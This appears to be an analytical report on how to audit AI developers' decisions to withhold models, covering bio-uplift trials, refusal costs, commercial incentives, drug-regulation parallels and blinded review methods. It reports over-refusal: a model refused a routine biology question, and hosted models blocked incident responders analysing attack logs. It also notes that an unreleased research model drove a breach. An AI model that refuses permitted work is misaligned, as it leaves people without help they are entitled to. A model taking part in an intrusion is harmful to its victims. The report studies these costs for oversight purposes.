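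Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that tests had shown its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The 2025 safeguards were mostly there to stop novices from recreating known weapons, so this result does not show that they were a false alarm. An auditor should ask Anthropic for the results of the further tests it promised in May 2025, which concerned novices.

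OpenAI used the gpt-oss delay to test how dangerous an attacker with the weights could make the model. Its staff retrained it to be as good at biology as they could, and even this version was at most slightly better than existing open models. The result was reassuring, but the delay still looks well judged because it was short and the test could have changed OpenAI's plans before the irreversible step of releasing the weights.

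Evo 2, a DNA sequence model from a non-profit research centre, is a rare case where outsiders could test the effect of leaving out training data. In 2025, academic researchers retrained it on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model recovered some of the missing ability, though it scored only 0.6 on one prediction test, where guessing would score 0.5. The exclusion was weak protection against skilled users, but the low score leaves it unclear how much danger there was to protect against.

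Anthropic went much further in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 and diverted almost all biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the narrow filter no longer seemed enough because models had become better at real scientific tasks and the company was worried about well-resourced groups. This concern differs from the one in 2025, and so does the evidence for it.

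### Trials of written work

In an uplift trial, some people get a model and others get only the internet, and researchers compare how well they do. The first notable trials, in 2024, found little effect. The research institute RAND had small teams plan biological attacks over several weeks, and graders found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a language model. OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Withholding the models of that time for fear of bioweapons would probably have been a false alarm, although trials this small could have missed a moderate effect.

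The results were more worrying by May 2025. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and Anthropic reported that people using Opus 4 without safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. This is the best evidence that the company had cause for concern when it made its decision, but the groups were too small to measure the effect precisely, and a better written plan does not show that someone could acquire a weapon.

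A later study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), supported the concern. In it, 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four problem sets that the experts had attempted. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

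About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study therefore makes the fears of 2025 look better founded and the safeguards of the time less useful. It is a weak test of Anthropic's new filters, though, because only 11% of participants used Opus 4.

By April 2026, models were helping a great deal with written work. *Claude Mythos Preview*, jc-aiwiki.pages.dev's summary of Anthropic's system card, describes a trial in which people wrote a virology protocol. Those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 11.6 for those with only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, according to *Section 2* of another set of notes on the card. In a separate trial, experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

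*Claude Mythos Preview*, the overview in those notes, adds that experts who probed the model gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift, and none gave it the top rating. These results fit Anthropic's judgement in April that the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons was low. They make the near-total block on Fable 5 two months later harder to defend, although Fable 5 was a newer model and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the model could give a malicious user "significant uplift".

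Such ratings come from few people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of a later model, notes that the expert tests may have involved fewer than ten people and that Anthropic asked no third party to check its conclusion. Even if none of ten experts gives a model the top rating, up to a quarter of all such experts might.

### Novices in the laboratory

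Written answers cannot show whether a novice could carry out the work. The research group Active Site ran the largest public trial to test this, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked without guidance on five tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either leading models with the safety classifiers switched off or only the internet.

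Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core steps, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). But people with models got further on average, and more of them completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

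This result is the least favourable to developers' caution in 2025. It suggests that the models they were guarding would have enabled few novices to do this work. But only nine people succeeded, so the interval for the core steps is wide, from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The trial began a month after Anthropic made its decision in May 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, so under the evidence standard they cannot count against that decision.

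A reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), makes the original result less reassuring for later models. In the original data, 56 of the 77 people with models seemed to have chosen the right materials for one task, but only 12 completed it, which suggested that they lacked hands-on skill. The participants' notebooks showed that many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so 41% of the people with a workable plan succeeded, about double the 21% that the original data implied.

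The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% probably overstates what everyone would achieve with good advice, since people who spotted a bad plan may also have been more careful in the lab. Even so, repeating the trial with current models could well show a larger effect, which would make the broader safeguards of 2026 look better.

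### Whether skill or knowledge is the obstacle

Many skeptics of the danger argue that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* makes this argument using historical cases. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had money and trained scientists but failed with biological weapons before it turned to nerve gas. If tacit knowledge is still the main obstacle, a model that answers questions adds little danger, and most biological restrictions have been false alarms.

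Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. Others who worry about AI add that models are getting better at troubleshooting.

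The Active Site trial gives each side some support. More than half of the people without a model learned to keep cells alive in culture, which fits the claim that beginners can pick up basic skills in weeks. But 94% of all participants failed to complete the core steps, despite having a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. Both groups also rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests they needed to see how to do things. The reanalysis favours the other side, because about half of those who started the task in question never had a workable plan.

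Researchers could test this more directly by giving a third group a correct plan written by an expert. If most of that group still failed, the obstacle would be a lack of hands-on skill. If most succeeded, better models would probably make novices more dangerous.

An auditor could learn little about the June 2026 block from either outcome. Anthropic imposed it largely because of skilled, well-resourced groups that already have laboratories and know how to use them. The argument from tacit knowledge hardly applies to such groups, and neither do the results of trials with undergraduates. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the biologists gained more than the students did, but the trial tested GPT-4, which is far too old for the result to settle how much newer models would help experts.

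### Expert forecasts

Forecasts can cover the whole chain from a model's answer to an epidemic, which no trial can do. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median expert did not expect AI to match such a team before 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025.

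By the experts' reasoning, the risk had already risen fivefold when Anthropic and OpenAI acted, which makes their caution look better. This increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. If risk instead rises only in line with the 1.4-fold improvement in the Active Site trial, the increase is 0.12 percentage points, or at least 120 expected deaths a year. Either figure could justify a narrow filter that rarely interrupts anyone, if it prevents a fair share of the harm. The tenfold difference matters much more for a block on nearly all of biology.

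The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models, together with compulsory screening of DNA orders, would bring the risk back down to 0.4%. A single developer's refusals could account for only part of that reduction.

Ten years without such an epidemic would do little to show which forecast is right. Someone who started out thinking annual risks of 0.3% and 1.5% equally plausible would still give the higher figure a 47% chance. Experts who were wrong by at least five years about when AI would reach the virologists' level may also have overestimated or underestimated the risk.

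### Attempts that developers have reported

According to Constantin, Amodei said in an October post that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. The five cases the company described in September are less clear-cut than that suggests.

In the first, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The platform that sent the request, which served dozens of researchers, then began sending such requests to a competitor's more permissive models. In the second, filters limited a researcher planning bird flu experiments to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help. The filters largely failed to intervene in the other three. In one, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox.

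Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, but others described the cases less carefully. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* presented them as examples of models "being used to develop biological weapons". Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. An auditor should record the cases as suspicious research, since much of the same work could lead to vaccines or medicines.

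The cases make Anthropic's 2026 concern about skilled users look better founded, because researchers with access to laboratories disguised where they were, and sometimes what they were doing, to use the models. The cases give hardly any support to the 2025 safeguards, because none of the five involved a novice. The first case also shows that one company's refusals have limited effect when a competitor will answer.

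Anthropic's contractor lapse, described earlier, is a rough check on how common misuse by ordinary users might be. No clear misuse was found among roughly 50,000 people, but by the rule of three, the true share could still be as high as 6 in 100,000, or 6,000 people among 100 million users. Contractors working under their own names are also probably less likely than other users to attempt misuse.

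### Counting refusals of legitimate biologists

Wrong refusals, unlike attacks, are common enough to count. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models a question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist graded two of the open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%.

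For that question, the refusal did not keep any information from anyone. The test used only one question, and the same biologist wrote it and graded the answers, so the test cannot show how often this happens. But the whole comparison cost $4.59, so an auditor could afford to test each new version of a filter on several hundred ordinary questions from working biologists.

Anthropic's published figures do not show how often biologists are refused. At the launch of Fable 5, it reported that safeguards intervene in under 5% of sessions, but that figure covers all users. If 2% of sessions concerned biology and the filter diverted 90% of them, this would add only 1.8 percentage points to the total, even though nearly every biologist would have met a refusal.

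In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a new filter had reduced biology-related diversions by about 85% in its tests. Without the number of diversions before the change, outsiders cannot work out how many remain. The reduction shows that the first filter caught a lot of harmless material, as the company had said it would. According to Anthropic, the alternative to that filter was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. The improvement mostly helped people asking health and classroom questions, because Fable 5 still diverted professional work in virology, toxicology and drug development.

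Independent biologists could provide a better measure by sorting a random sample of blocked requests into harmless, dangerous and unclear. If they found nothing dangerous in 300, the rule of three would put the dangerous share of all blocked requests below about 1%. The "unclear" group might be large, since even Anthropic's investigators could not establish what the scientists in their five cases intended. The auditor should therefore report wrong refusals as a range. Someone also has to draw the sample while the restriction is in force, because Anthropic deletes nearly all records of traffic on its Mythos-class models after 30 days.

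Such a sample would leave out biologists who had given up asking or switched to another model. If many leave, the number of refusals falls even though the filter is no better. Anthropic could avoid this problem by running its public filter on requests from scientists in its life sciences verification programme, without blocking any, and counting how many it would have blocked. Most of those would be wrong refusals, though scientists who pass the checks may ask more specialised questions than the average biologist.

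## What withholding costs, and who bears or gains from it

Biologists who are wrongly refused are one of several groups that lose when a developer withholds something. In the expected-cost test set out earlier, their losses all count toward C, the cost of the delay. A restriction was overcautious only if C exceeded the harm the developer could expect it to prevent. A critic who calls a decision overcautious therefore needs to estimate C, just as the developer needs to estimate the danger.

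### The kinds of cost

| Cost | Who bears it | How an auditor could estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost access | Defenders and researchers whom the developer did not admit | Compare their work with that of similar organisations that got in |
| Claims nobody can check | People who have to act on the developer's word | Record how long outsiders waited to test each claim, and which claims changed as a result |
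| Delayed benefits | Ordinary customers | Multiply the model's value over the next best one by the number of users and the length of the delay |
| Concentrated power | Rivals of the admitted organisations, and the public | Compare accepted and rejected applicants by size, sector and country |
| Lost lead | The developer and its investors | Compare sales forecasts from before the decision with actual sales |

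Evidence that early access helped some organisations is also evidence of what others lost without it. Mosk's estimate that large Glasswing members disclosed 40% to 120% more software flaws is a starting point for measuring both. It probably overstates the loss for most outsiders, because Anthropic picked organisations with especially important software and offered them free usage. Comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed would be fairer. A developer with more qualified applicants than places could also admit them in random order, which would make the comparison more reliable.

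Price can exclude people too. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 for each million tokens (word fragments) that Mythos Preview read and $125 for each million it wrote. The June models cost less than half as much, but Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) still argued that the gap between "haves and have-nots" in security had widened, because a defender needed both approval and money to use Mythos 5. A large model is expensive to run under any release policy, so an auditor should count only the part of this gap that the restriction caused.

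When outsiders can't check claims about a withheld model, people can end up making decisions based on bad information. GPT-2's critics complained in 2019 that withholding obstructed reproducible science, and Schneier objected to the secrecy around Glasswing's results. Outsiders were able to test the claim about Mythos's ability to build exploits within weeks of hearing it. The claim about its ability to find flaws took longer to test and held up only in a weaker form. A company that reorganised its security team around the stronger version may have wasted some of the effort.

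The benefit lost to a delay, like marginal risk, depends on how much better the model is than its substitutes. Suppose a million customers would each have gained $50 a month from a new model compared with the best one they already had. A two-month delay would cost them $100 million. If the older model was nearly as good and the gain was only $5 a month, the delay would cost them $10 million.

The US government's export order of June 2026 offers a rare chance to measure this gain, because it cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 at once for reasons unrelated to their work. An auditor could check how much more the same customers got done after access returned. The return is more informative than the shutdown because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days when they lost it.

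Concentrated power is the hardest harm of withholding to quantify. Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview, and it also decides what Fable 5 will refuse to do for security teams around the world. Forrester noted that Anthropic does so without "any real public governance structure". Part of the harm is a loss of accountability, so an auditor should describe it separately instead of including it in a dollar total.

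Restrictions also burden the people who respect them most. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, and then used it regularly. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents. If the account is right, these users had the model two months before security researchers outside the programme could use even the filtered version.

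An auditor should not count the developer's lost lead twice. If a customer who couldn't buy Mythos paid OpenAI instead, Anthropic lost a sale, but society lost only the difference in value between the two models, which is already part of the delayed benefits. According to Constantin, Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier, which would make losing the lead a further cost to society. That may be true, but it is hard to test, and a developer could use it to defend almost any release.

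### The responders whom commercial models refused

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows how these costs can arise in an emergency. Staff had to work out what the intruder had done from a long log that contained many real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent this material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

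The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own servers. Hugging Face said AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in the log from leaving the company.

Hugging Face did not name the models at first. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that Hugging Face's later technical account identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". Both models were on public sale, but a capability the responders tried to use was withheld. Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos to selected organisations was a separate matter.

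The cost in this case was probably small because the responders had a substitute in GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai had released on 16 June, about three weeks before the attack began. Without a capable open model, they might have needed days instead of hours, while they were still working out which credentials the intruder had taken. A hospital or small business without servers that could run such a model could have faced that delay even in July. An auditor should therefore judge the cost of a refusal by what the person who was refused could do next.

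Z.ai gained from the refusals because Hugging Face, an American company, had publicly relied on its model in a crisis. Hugging Face had tried American models first (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). If many defenders have the same experience, safeguards on American models will push some of them towards Chinese ones, and American developers will see less of how defenders work.

This is still a single incident. Commey notes that nobody ran a matched comparison, so it is unknown how often hosted models refuse such work, how long an exemption would take to obtain, or how much GLM-5.2 contributed. Hugging Face also runs a platform for open models, so it benefits when one does well. But it said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a tested model of their own ready before an attack.

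Researchers could measure the cost properly by giving teams of responders the same old attack records. Some teams would use a hosted model with normal safeguards, some a hosted model with the safeguards lifted for verified users, and some an open model. The researchers would then compare how long each team took and how much it missed. If the verified teams did as well as the others, a developer could avoid most of this cost by approving responders quickly. Commey suggests an emergency mode for identified responders, with access tied to a specific case and reviewed afterwards.

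### Risks that remain inside the company

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the intrusion came mainly from OpenAI's unreleased research model, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, was also involved. OpenAI (2026) described the unreleased model as a research prototype that it never intended to release. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the prototype and cut off researchers' access.

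OpenAI had no plan to release the prototype, so this was not a decision to withhold a finished model. But it shows that a developer's own testing and use of a model still carry risks when the public has no access. In the expected-cost test, these risks limit r, the share of the harm that a delay can prevent. If a fifth of the expected harm would come from internal use, r cannot exceed 0.8, even if no outsider ever gets access.

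Releasing the prototype would have added the risk of public misuse without removing the internal risk, so the incident does not show that OpenAI should have released it. But a developer that withholds a model while its own staff and AI agents use it heavily should not get full credit for caution, and an auditor should ask what controls applied inside the company.

### Whether withholding is marketing

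Many critics think developers withhold models mainly because it makes them look powerful. Six days after the announcement, Schneier (2026) called it "very much a PR play by Anthropic" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. He suspected that OpenAI had then announced a restricted model to get some of the attention. Marcus, who had complained about "scare, hype, release", also pointed out that Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale just as companies were starting to limit their spending on AI. He implied that Anthropic chose the timing because it needed sales. An auditor could check this by finding out when the classifiers were ready.

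Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* accepts that Anthropic is sincere and that its cautious roll-out of Mythos was probably justified, but argues that the company's safety policies keep turning out to be good for its business. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden limits on requests to help build advanced language models. It said the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that it did not want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards. After criticism, it began openly passing such requests to a weaker model instead.

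Amodei answered the general charge in the October post that Constantin reported, writing that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outside evidence roughly supports him. Epoch AI's central estimates put Mythos about four months of ordinary progress ahead of GPT-5.5, and the 63 days between the announcement and the release of Fable 5 are about half that lead. Anthropic also committed $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, in addition to the usage credits for partners.

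Restricting the model cost Anthropic less overall than this suggests. Its staff kept using the model, some partners' usage brought in revenue, and the announcement brought publicity that other companies would have had to buy. The restriction also made it harder for competitors to train cheaper models on its answers (distillation), so Anthropic may have kept some of its technical lead. If Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve the public in April, the restriction cost it even less.

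A developer's motive for withholding a model is a separate question from whether withholding it was justified. OpenAI seems to have been sincere about GPT-2, though its alarm about political propaganda was probably false. A developer that cared only about publicity could also withhold a model that was dangerous. Schneier called the Mythos announcement a PR play, but he wrote in the same post that everyone panicking about AI hacking was "correct about the problem", though nobody could predict the timing.

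The expected-cost test gives the same result whether the chief executive was worried about criminals or about the share price, but motive does affect how far an auditor should trust the developer's evidence. If a company would have issued the same warning about a harmless model, the warning is no evidence of danger, and the auditor has to rely on tests that outsiders can repeat, such as ExploitBench. A company that profits from a restriction may also be slow to lift it once the danger has passed.

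The limits on building language models need more scrutiny than the limits on hacking. Outsiders have tested how well Mythos builds exploits, and the results support much of Anthropic's concern. The danger of helping a rival developer is far harder to measure, and Anthropic would gain from hindering rivals even if there were no danger.

### Private incentives and the public interest

A developer compares its own gains and losses, whereas an auditor has to consider everyone's. Commey represents the developer's net gain as its profit minus the share of the harm it bears, for instance through lawsuits or a damaged reputation. The example below uses invented figures for two decisions and assumes the developer bears 10% of any harm.

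| Effect of withholding | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | $300 million | $100 million |
| Benefits that outsiders lose | $200 million | $200 million |
| Change in the developer's profit | −$50 million | +$20 million |
| Net effect on everyone | +$50 million | −$80 million |
| Net effect on the developer | −$20 million | +$30 million |

The developer would do better for itself by releasing model A, which it should withhold, and by withholding model B, which it should release.

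Making the developer pay for more of the harm solves only the first problem. If it pays for 20% instead of 10%, it gains $10 million by withholding model A, so its interest matches everyone else's. But its gain from withholding model B also rises, to $40 million. Liability for misuse gives the developer no reason to consider the defenders and customers it shuts out, who usually cannot sue over a model they never had.

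Commey gives reasons to expect developers to make both errors, withholding too much and releasing too much. Restricted access protects a developer's subscription income, keeps customers dependent on it and gives it data on how they use the model. The developer gets these benefits whether or not defenders fix anything in the meantime. Publishing weights can also benefit the developer by winning users, setting a technical standard or undercutting a competitor's product, while other people suffer most of the harm from misuse. Meta, for example, has acknowledged that it benefits when other companies adopt its open Llama models.

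An auditor should not assume that commercial pressure always favours release. For a company that sells hosted access, the pressure to earn revenue usually favours putting a new model on sale, but not publishing its weights.

### The comparison with drug approval

Drug regulators have faced the problem of unseen harm for much longer. If a regulator approves a harmful drug, patients and journalists can identify the victims. But if it spends two extra years reviewing a drug that would save 10,000 lives a year, 20,000 people die, and hardly any of their families know that the drug could have helped. Officials therefore have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one.

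The best-known attempt to measure such a loss concerns a law that the US Congress passed in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries that had approved it. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. The new law required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

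In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used trends from before the law to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without it. The actual number had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, and he attributed most of the fall to the law. He estimated the value of the missing drugs from what people had been willing to pay for new ones, and compared it with the money patients saved by avoiding useless drugs. He concluded that the losses were much larger than the savings.

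Later researchers questioned how much of the decline was due to the law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, which had no equivalent law for most of that time. This suggests that regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug and that something else, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, explains the rest of the decline.

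The political scientist Daniel Carpenter pointed out in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that even before the 1962 law, FDA officials were considering whether drugs worked, so the years before it don't fully show what happens without the rule. Peltzman's measure of value is also open to doubt, because doctors and patients could easily pay for ineffective drugs when manufacturers didn't have to prove that their drugs worked.

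Someone estimating what was lost by withholding an AI model could blame the restriction for delaying benefits that would have been slow to arrive anyway, measure the delay from the wrong date, or treat enthusiasm for a new model as proof of its value. The British comparison suggests looking at what people achieved with a similar model that another developer did not restrict.

Thomas also found, in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), that FDA rules severely reduced the research productivity of smaller American drug companies, while the largest companies were much less affected and gained sales as their competition weakened. AI restrictions could have a similar effect if only large organisations can get through an approval process or afford the approved model. An audit that reported only the total cost would not show who lost and who gained.

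The comparison with drugs has limits. The harm from a drug falls mostly on the people who take it, and they may accept the risk in return for a benefit, whereas the victims of a cyberattack usually gain nothing from the attacker's model. Drug reviews also usually take longer than the roughly four months, from February to June, that Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public. Peltzman's argument is therefore a good reason to measure what people lose when a release is delayed, but it does not show that AI developers are too cautious.

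The people deciding also have different incentives. An FDA official loses no sales by delaying a drug, but an AI developer usually loses sales by delaying a model, which offsets some of the temptation to be too careful. The officials who ordered the June 2026 suspension had incentives much closer to the FDA's. They would have faced blame for an attack that used Fable 5, while Anthropic and its customers bore the losses from shutting the model down.

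## The records and judging methods an audit needs

Developers and officials who restrict a model have something to gain or lose by it, so the reasons they give afterwards are weak evidence of why they acted. An auditor needs a file that the developer wrote before anyone knew the outcome, and reviewers who can judge that file without being swayed by the outcome.

Commey's published proposal covers part of such a method. It describes a release memorandum in which the developer states the period the decision covers, lists the groups it affects, and estimates each group's chance of getting the capability with and without a release. The developer also gives its evidence on how well each group could use access for attacks or protection, and defines the conditions for reopening the decision.

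The two panels, the scoring of the file's forecasts, the fixed review dates and the form of the verdict combine practices from medicine, forensic science, academic reviewing and weather forecasting. They are not in Commey's proposal, and nobody appears to have tried the combination on an AI model.

### The decision file

The expected-cost test requires both the feared harms and the losses from delay, but Commey's memorandum does not explicitly include either. Adding them brings the file to six items. The table shows how much of each item OpenAI and Anthropic made public.

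| Item | In Commey's memorandum | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared harms | No | Four malicious uses, listed in February 2019 | Cyberattacks, described in April 2026 |
| Actors concerned | Yes | Three groups of abusers, in a report months later | In May, "almost anyone in the world" |
| Time to a substitute | Yes | No date, only a warning that others could copy the work | Six to twelve months, given in May without a probability |
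| Planned protective work | Only as a reason to reopen | Time for the field to discuss the model | Money and early access, apparently with no target for fixes |
| Cost of delay | No | Apparently none | Apparently none |
| Conditions for reopening | Yes | A promise to discuss the decision again in six months | Stronger safeguards, with no measure of how strong |

Anthropic's plans for protective work were the most concrete part of the record on the day of the decision. *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (Tarre, 2026) lists the usage credits, donations and early access that the company promised, which are inputs rather than results. Commey suggests tying a defender-first window to milestones such as tested patches and the number of open-source components covered, which an auditor could check.

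Several of Anthropic's other entries came too late to count as part of an original file. When the company cited the lack of strong enough safeguards in May, it already had six weeks of results from its partners. In June, it estimated that a major attack on the code of most partners could affect more than 100 million people per partner. This estimate would have helped a reviewer judge the size of the feared harm if Anthropic had recorded it in April.

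Developers can publish a lot without covering these items. The document Anthropic released with Mythos Preview runs to 244 pages, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, but it is mainly about the model, while most of the records an audit needs concern attackers, defenders and customers. Developers are also unlikely to fill this gap unprompted. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers about their reporting on matters such as bias and energy use, and found that developers gave this reporting low priority unless sales or legal compliance depended on it.

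A developer may have good reason to keep the file secret at first, since a list of feared attacks could help attackers. The developer could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the file, as Anthropic did for unpatched flaws. A hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the hash was published, but not that it was the only version. A developer could publish hashes of one alarming file and one reassuring file, then reveal whichever looked better later. Depositing a single copy with an outside body on the day of the decision would prevent this.

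The developer also has to keep records while the restriction lasts. Commey lists several, including who received access, how long protection took to deploy, how often hosted models refused defensive work, and when substitutes appeared. Without these records, he argues, nobody can tell whether the restriction provided a real head start or just privileged access that protected no one.

### Two panels and a comparison

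With the file in hand, the audit has three steps.

1. One panel reads the file without knowing the outcome and decides whether withholding the model was reasonable. Before any discussion, each member writes down a verdict and a plausible range for each input to the expected-cost test.
2. A second panel, which does not see that verdict, examines events. It establishes when substitutes arrived, what defenders fixed, which attacks followed and whom the restriction shut out, and estimates how much harm the delay prevented.
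3. The auditor compares the two results and traces any difference to a particular estimate in the file.

In the earlier example, the developer expected a delay costing $200 million to prevent 30% of the harm, a benefit worth $300 million. The first panel finds the developer's figures sensible and the decision reasonable. The second panel finds that attackers had a good substitute within weeks, so the delay could have prevented at most 10% of the harm. That benefit would be worth at most $100 million, half of what the delay cost. The developer misjudged how soon attackers would have a substitute, and it now knows to improve that estimate.

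The results can also differ the other way. The first panel might find that the developer had no good reason to expect a long lead, while the second finds that the developer's rivals happened to be slow. The restriction would then have been useful by luck, and the developer should still change how it makes these decisions.

### How well blinding works

Medicine has the most evidence on why the first panel should not know the outcome. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Reviewers were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was permanent.

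A recent experiment suggests that careful reflection does not remove the effect of knowing the outcome. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, had 62 supervisors grade trainee doctors' reasoning from 1 to 10. The same reasoning scored 6.26 on average when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The pass mark on the Dutch scale is 6, so the bad outcome turned the average score from a pass into a fail. The scores did not change significantly when the supervisors graded again after writing detailed feedback.

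The bias also affected the feedback, which contained an average of 2.35 critical points after a bad outcome and 1.80 after a good one. But about 97% of all the points were about the trainee's reasoning, and hardly any mentioned the outcome. An auditor who read one reviewer's feedback would have had little sign that the outcome had prompted some of the criticism. So asking a panel to explain its judgments is a poor substitute for hiding the outcome from it.

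Hiding the outcome can change what reviewers find. Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, mixed a scan from a settled lawsuit with five others to resemble ordinary emergency work. The lawsuit rested on a one-millimetre widening of joints in the spine, which four expert witnesses for the patient had seen. None of the 31 radiologists who read the scan without knowing about the lawsuit reported it. One scan cannot show how often witnesses see things that aren't there, and the widening may have been real but very hard to spot. Either way, the experts' claim that a competent radiologist should have reported it looks weak.

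That result depended on the decoys. Hugh and Dekker (2009), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence*, argue that most remedies for these biases do little because reviewers almost always learn the outcome. A radiologist who gets a scan from a lawyer starts by looking for what somebody missed. They say the only exact solution is to slip the scan unannounced into routine work, and that this almost never happens in Australian legal practice. Hickie (2002), in *Hindsight bias in medicolegal expert reports*, wrote that he could usually predict the bad outcome from the first few paragraphs of a brief.

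A reviewer who gets a file on a withheld model might likewise guess that something went wrong, or that critics accused the developer of scaremongering. The panel should therefore read several files together, including some on released models and some that are invented. Leonard Berlin, a radiologist quoted in Yee's *AJR study finds holes in malpractice expert witness testimony*, called blinded panels "impractical and naive" for courts, where a jury hears one expert from each side. That objection carries less weight for an audit, which has no jury, though reading a long file takes much more time than reading a scan.

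Studies of academic peer review suggest how often people see through anonymity. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to guess who wrote the papers, and 74% to 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. But when Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers anonymously at two other conferences, more than a third admitted searching online for a paper they had been assigned. Anonymity seems to hold fairly well for obscure material that reviewers don't look up.

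### When everybody knows the case

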